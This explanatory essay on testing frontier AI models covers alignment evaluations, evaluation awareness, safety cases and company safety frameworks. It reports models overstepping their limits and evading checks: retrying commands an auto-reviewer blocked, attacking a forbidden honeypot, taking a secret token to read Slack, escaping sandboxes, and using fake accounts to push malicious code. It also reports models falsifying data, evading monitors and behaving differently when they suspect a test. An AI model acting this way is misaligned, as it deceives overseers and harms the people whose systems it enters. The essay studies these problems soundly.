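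Suppose testers score a model's ability from 0 to 100 and consider 80 dangerous. The model scores 50. They think better elicitation could add 10 points, and new models from the same developer have been gaining 4 points a month. The developer can then claim for (80 − 50 − 10) ÷ 4 = 5 months that its models are below the dangerous level, and has to test again before then. If the model had scored 66, the claim would last only one month. These numbers are made up, and a real developer would have to defend each of them, but an inspector would at least know which ones to question. The idea resembles the proposal to build up confidence in a new aircraft six months at a time.

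The method needs scores that rise gradually, and Zero Energy shows why. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months after METR received the finished GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers had recorded only whether a model took over the network, they would have seen the success rate jump from 0% to 100% between one model and its successor, with no warning. They would need to measure how far each model got, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps.

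DeepMind's safety case relied on Gemini lacking certain abilities. External reviewers noted that some of these, such as situational awareness, also make a model more useful, so the company will be working to add them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore recommends that a developer justify how long its claim will hold and say in advance what behavior would invalidate it.

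For biology, METR's post proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quick tests used between them are still informative. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while the experiment was running. Finding skilled organizers is a bigger problem than money, since companies could share the cost and adding another model to a trial is cheap.

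All of this works only if someone can act on a bad result. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues point out that a safety case for such a model has to look much further ahead. It has to cover every tool and training method that people may invent while the copies are in use, which is far more than a five-month claim has to cover.

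### Where inability still holds in late 2026

For cyberattacks, developers of the most capable models can largely no longer use the inability argument. OpenAI wrote before GPT-6 Astra's release that it could not rule out the Critical level, and Zero Energy has since made it harder to deny that Astra has reached that level. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", so it could still argue that Sol was incapable of the worst attacks, but not that it was harmless. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, no developer of comparable agents can easily claim that its agents are unable to break into another company's computers.

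In biology, the strength of the evidence that models can't help an attacker depends on who the attacker is. For beginners, the wet-lab trial is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 added little, and METR's post reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It is poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. A trial with teams of experts designing new weapons would be much harder to run. The post urges researchers to start piloting such studies, and until someone has done one, there is no trial result to support a claim that models can't help these teams.

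Scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, is also a doubtful case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's safety case but relies mainly on control. It says there is a "strong case" for removing the inability part, partly because a model able to recognize a test could hide what it can do.

Inability is still a sensible argument for the many models less capable than the leaders. Dozens of models exceed the European compute threshold, but only a few are at the frontier. If a model fails every task by a wide margin in a demanding, well-elicited test, and its developer keeps control of the weights, an authority can reasonably leave it alone until the next test. For the few models at the frontier, developers now have to argue instead that their safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well.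 OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra accordingly describes monitoring everything the model does and training it to resist attempts to get around its refusals.

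## Testing how a capable model behaves

A model that can break into a hardened network may still be safe to use if it doesn't try to, or if safeguards stop it when it does. The objection of 2016 to 2022 was mainly about models this capable, because a weak model can be harmless without being aligned. Testers study such models with alignment evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

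In a capability test, the testers tell the model to do something harmful, whereas in an alignment evaluation they usually give it a harmless task and leave it able to do the harmful thing.

### Building a temptation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such tests. One uses Auto-review, a feature of the company's coding tool in which a second model checks risky commands and blocks the unsafe ones. Each run starts just after Auto-review has blocked a command. The model can give up, look for a safer method, retry nearly the same command, or exploit a hole that the testers left in the reviewer's setup. The last two count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

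Another test gives the model a chance to cheat. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a capture-the-flag benchmark and put a second copy of the hidden text in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. This "honeypot" was easier to break into than the real target. A well-behaved model should leave it alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs.

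| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review has blocked a command | Retrying it or evading the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the task | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| An easier, forbidden target is nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on it | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges the model to misbehave | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
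| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Causing harm such as an unauthorized purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI ran these tests without the model's usual safeguards, so the rates describe the model alone. It also built the Auto-review and warning tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have been trained on them. Its good scores on them suggest that what it learned from other tasks carried over.

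The wording of a task can greatly change the result. For the same system card, the British institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), sometimes inventing identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the testers stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent). The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the scenario. A regulator could require a standard scenario, as the packaging rule does, but developers could then train their models on it.

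Unlike the children in the packaging test, these scenarios are also not a sample of later use. OpenAI came closer by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and let the new model continue, while another AI simulated the computer's responses. A third model then compared each replay with the original and picked the replay as the real one 42.6 percent of the time. The expected rate would be 50 percent if the two were indistinguishable.

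An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged replay, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Astra's rate of serious oversteps is about one in 1,600 tasks, so a company running 100,000 such tasks a day would see about 63. But OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers', and does not treat the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Astra did worse than Sol in one respect, since the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials.

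### From 39 percent to 3 percent

In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the new model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to leave. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The result matters beyond the select customers who get Mythos, because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with more safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

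The fall from 39 percent is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, so it is reasonable to conclude that Mythos 5.2 crosses this boundary much less often than Mythos 5 in these scenarios. The gap between 3.1 and 3.3 percent is much weaker evidence of a difference. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios per model, for example, the counts would be 31 and 33, a gap of two, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight.

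We can't tell from the fall how often Mythos 5.2 will cross a boundary when customers use it. The scenarios were meant to make escape easy, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But an agent with more valuable credentials nearby, or a harder task, might be more likely to cross one. The cause of the fall is also uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why newer models behave better. The models may have had better training, or they may more often detect that they are being tested.

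No authority has set a pass mark for this behavior, and it isn't obvious what the mark should be. A rate of 3.1 percent would be terrible for an agent that runs thousands of times a day on a system that holds a bank's passwords, and perhaps tolerable for one that tidies files on a spare laptop. An authority could instead require each new model to do no worse than the last one on a fixed set of tests. It could enforce that rule, but compliance would show only that the models had not got worse.

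For now, companies rate their own models in words. In June, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 later left its sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Both findings can be true, because an overall score averages over many situations and can be low even when the rate in one of them is high. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosing several incidents, and in November it gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating. These ratings are expert judgments, and another expert could choose a different word for the same results.

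### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Testers infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests, assuming that it behaves the same way in both. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and breaks a rule in 3 of the 100. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, it should break the rule about 3 percent of the time in use. If all three violations happened in the four scenarios it took for real, its rate in use could be 75 percent. If it broke the rule only because it thought nothing was at stake, the rate could be zero. The test score is 3 percent in all three cases. However,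 a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it is being tested.

Models can also wrongly believe they are in a test, which can make them more dangerous. In July 2026, during the British institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real harm, according to AISI (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

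Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

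For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was fake. Good behavior is harder to interpret. In a simulated research task designed by Apollo Research, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained what harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the same arithmetic as for the 50 failed hacking attempts, its true rate in that exact situation is below 0.015 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

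Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Apollo had little time to test, and across its tests Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. More runs would not have helped, because they would also have looked like tests.

Testers can partly correct for this. When OpenAI replayed employees' tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, though it doesn't account for suspicions the models didn't write down.

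Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior. The complaint seems fair. Testers could run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and publish how often the tested behavior occurs in each. A small difference would make the scores more believable, though the model might still recognize the second version as a test.

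### A safety case with one step missing

A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case, as an aircraft maker does, to argue that a capable model is safe. A safety case starts with a *claim* about a particular system in a particular use. The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller steps and explains why together they are enough to establish it. Each step needs *evidence*, such as a test result.

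When the inability argument fails, the developer can turn to control, the argument that safeguards will prevent harm. Testers can check this fairly directly by telling the model to defeat the safeguards. But this also tests ability, so the control argument, like the inability argument, weakens as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The more often a model can defeat its safeguards, the more the developer has to rely on the argument that the model is trustworthy and won't try to.

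Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI agent to maintain its patient-record software. The developer claims the agent will not seriously damage the records in the next six months, and argues as follows.

| Step | Evidence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can change the live records only through a few approved commands | Access settings, and security testers' attempts to get around them | Familiar to inspectors, though a capable model may find a hole that the testers missed |
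| 2. If the agent attempts something harmful, a monitor usually stops it | Exercises in which testers order the agent to do damage | Measurable, but weaker for models that can evade monitors |
| 3. The agent rarely attempts anything harmful in tests | Alignment evaluations | Measurable and improving |
| 4. The agent attempts it no more often in the hospital than in tests | **No accepted evidence** | **The missing step** |

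Step 4 can change the result greatly. If the hospital gives the agent 10,000 tasks and it oversteps at the 0.063 percent rate from OpenAI's replay, it will make about six harmful attempts. A monitor that stops 95 percent of them lets through 0.3 on average. If the agent oversteps ten times as often in the hospital, about three get through. The developer could use a better monitor, but how much better it needs to be also depends on the rate in the hospital.

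Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's attempts, like the failures of two separate units on an airplane. They may not be independent, because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out. A monitor with the same training as the agent might share its blind spots or accept the same bad excuse for an action. The paper therefore proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company and check specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent running without authorization, and can themselves be trusted.

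There is good evidence that alignment testing is improving. Testers now put models in realistic situations that tempt them to misbehave, count failures over thousands of runs, and hold some tests back until training has ended. They can detect large differences between models, and both OpenAI and an outside group found a large improvement in Astra. A regulator could already use such results to compare models or to question a developer whose new model did worse.

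But a hospital would learn from a certificate what to expect in use, and nobody can yet fill in step 4 to the standard aviation inspectors would expect. The British institute, which has done many of these tests, writes that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

### Looking inside

An inspector could in principle examine the model itself instead of running test scenarios. As a model processes text, its network produces millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, such as whether a certain pattern means the model is planning to deceive someone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that this research might succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. A test that could reveal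 a model's intentions would supply much of step 4.

Auditing models for unsafe thinking has proved hard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the field's unsolved problems. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering toward more immediately useful problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Anthropic's team reported a similar change. It had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

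Lindsey explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more of what goes wrong. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into words in monitors for its deployed models. These tools also help investigators work out why a model misbehaved, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

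Interpretability tools, like behavioral tests, are more informative when they find a problem than when they don't. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little". To turn such a tool into a pass-or-fail test, an authority would have to know how often it misses a model with harmful intentions. Researchers can train models to have harmful intentions and see whether the tool finds them. But intentions that arise by accident in ordinary training may look different inside the network, and nobody has a collection of known cases to check against.

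### What the new proofs are about

Proof would be better than either kind of test, because it covers cases that nobody has tried. Russell hoped that researchers would one day prove AI systems safe, and AI has since made proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Earlier, experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating-system kernel, seL4.

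One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. "Memory error" has an exact definition, and a proof can follow the effects of the library's instructions one by one. All 123 libraries are ordinary code of this kind. Claude wrote the proofs, but they establish nothing about how Claude behaves. A theorem about a model's conduct would need an equally exact definition of, say, deceiving a user, and Yudkowsky's question about what such a theorem would state is still open.

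Proofs could do more for step 1 of the hospital's safety case, because the software that confines an agent is ordinary code too. Anthropic says that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. A proof that the sandbox software never allows such access could rule out such flaws. It would not have prevented the four break-ins by Claude models, because someone had set up the test with a working internet connection.

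## Company safety frameworks and what happened when thresholds were reached

Nobody can yet certify that a highly capable model will behave well in use, but companies release such models every few months. The leading developers decide whether to release a model by following a developer safety framework, a published policy listing the capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it applies when they appear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models that reached a threshold in their frameworks, or came so close that the company couldn't tell whether they had, so we can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

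### If a model can, then the company must

A safety framework consists mainly of conditional promises. The company describes in advance a level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before training the model further or releasing it. For instance, if a model could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, its developer might first have to make the model hard to trick and its weights hard to steal. A company can promise this without defining safe AI or knowing when the capability will arrive.

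Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because Anthropic expected to understand later models better when they were closer. Anthropic hoped that the policy would force its own staff to finish safeguards before a launch and that competitors would copy it. The company also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act.

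Competitors copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies made voluntary promises to publish frameworks of this kind and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had a framework by early 2026.

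The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework as Flynn, King and Dragan describe it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a post they updated in April 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
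| Example of a threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | "Critical" for cybersecurity: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | The model can change people's beliefs and behavior so much in high-stakes situations that severe harm is likely |
| Safeguards | At least the ASL-3 protections | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at release | Measures that reduce the risk to a manageable level, set out in a safety case |
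| Consequence | No general promise to pause; Anthropic promises delays only in certain competitive situations | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | The company reviews the safety case before an external launch |

The companies disagree about which dangers need a threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation. Anthropic's table of thresholds does not include hacking, the capability that led OpenAI to stop some of its work in 2026. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

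### Anthropic switches on ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which were meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Software classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Vetted users with a legitimate need can get an exemption. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and has tightened security around the model's weights.

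Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its models had crossed the threshold for its ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. In February 2026 it wrote that the ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible", at a reasonable cost, and that its safety policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers.

Anthropic had been adjusting the rules, however. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the policy's required sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. In the new version of the policy, it extended the deadline to six months and replaced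 the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement.

Anthropic also demoted autonomous replication, which Barnes's team had tested first, from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. The company no longer thought this ability, at the level originally described, called for ASL-3 safeguards.

In the same month that it switched on ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the standard so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the safeguards than if one of the few employees able to steal the weights did so. The argument is reasonable, and an independent regulator might have accepted it, but Anthropic could make the change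 without a regulator's approval.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped this language.

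Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. In Grace's game, a player likewise does best by building when the rival builds, unless the risk of catastrophe is very high.

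Anthropic also gave practical reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected, so crossing one did not make a strong public case for action. The American government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND described protecting model weights against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

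The new policy lists separately what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not cause a catastrophe with such a model. Doing so would probably require much better security. Anthropic has therefore published a standard that it considers adequate but says it cannot promise to meet alone.

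It does promise to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

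Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. Anthropic described this situation as likely, and it is the one in which a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must assess the dangers from all its public models, and from internal models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, it has to explain what the models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy commits Anthropic to acknowledging a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company does not treat as firm commitments but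 will publicly grade itself on.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

Outside review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic itself judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust judge whether the redactions are significant. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism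 as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold for automated research, which triggers this review. In early February 2026, the threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but found this increasingly hard to rule out without subjective judgments. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July.

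Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to keep accelerating. For example, if the computing power used for training and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, a year's progress is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

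The July revision also settled a harder case, in which AI tools make research far faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend would probably continue instead of accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of Anthropic's research without triggering an outside review.

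### GovAI's criticisms and its change of mind

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies the release anyway would get much less attention. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

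They argued that Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They said that if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation. They added that the new reports still leave the company "grading its own homework".

But the old promise had been weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also noted an argument that the promise gave the company an incentive not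 to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures.

They eventually took a more favorable view. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they knew of no other leading company that explained its release decisions in such a structured way.

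Their verdict seems fair on honesty. It is less reassuring about control, because under the old policy a critic could at least point to a sentence that Anthropic had violated. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a serious risk, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply fully. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed.

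### What OpenAI stopped

That same month OpenAI did stop some of its work. Its framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

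OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. On August 18 it was still rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, which a different model had carried out in July. The table breaks down the work OpenAI stopped, based on its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its September 1 post, *Path to Astra* (2026).

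| Work that stopped | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI checked each workload before letting it resume |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in | Resumed after two weeks, at first on a smaller scale |
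| Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical rating | Many workloads were still paused on August 18 |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Higher requirements for the safety and security of training | OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated separately | Still on hold on September 1 |

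Only the pause on internal Astra work clearly follows from the threshold. The break-in would have been a good reason to stop the other work even if OpenAI had never published a framework, so the episode is weaker evidence that if-then promises work than it first appears.

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra either; work that met the new controls could continue. On a strict reading, this broke the rule, because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that the new controls were that standard. Both readings fit the text, and no outside body had the authority to choose between them.

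### How OpenAI settled the rating

On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Benchmark scores contributed to this judgment, but they had problems. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, and in one task it had recalled a different flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

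The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised without being allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once. In 29 hours it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra found a way within 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

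The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's account of the expert tests described one browser and one operating system, and the outside testers at Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used the vague wording to argue that two systems are not "many". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which the British institute's later results on Zero Energy support.

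### The release

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack something, or it could attack something on its own. Against malicious users, OpenAI relied on the model's refusals, on classifiers that block dangerous answers, and on restrictions for suspicious accounts. In a test that used tricks to get hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Four outside companies looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some bypasses that got help with developing exploits, and it added countermeasures.

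OpenAI relied first on Astra's training to prevent unauthorized actions by the model itself, and then on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API, because they carry no lasting identifier that links them.

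OpenAI released Astra on September 3. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The lasting restriction applied to advanced hacking work. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw with the ordinary safeguards, compared with 92 percent with the settings for Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. Defenders need such demonstrations to find out which flaws are urgent, but attackers could use them too, so the restriction's effectiveness depends on the quality of the vetting.

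OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommended the release, and top management made the final decision. Under the framework, a committee of the board oversees such decisions. The group used an internal report on the safeguards, and the public got a summary that left out details useful to attackers. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised the company for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that Critical was "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". It called for a registry of models that have crossed important thresholds, along with the tests behind each rating.

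### Are the frameworks standards?

The frameworks have something for each of the five parts of a rule, but much of it depends on the company's judgment.

The frameworks apply broadly within each company. OpenAI's covers any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. But this written scope did not guarantee full coverage. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run that used tools. None of the frameworks binds a competitor that has not written its own.

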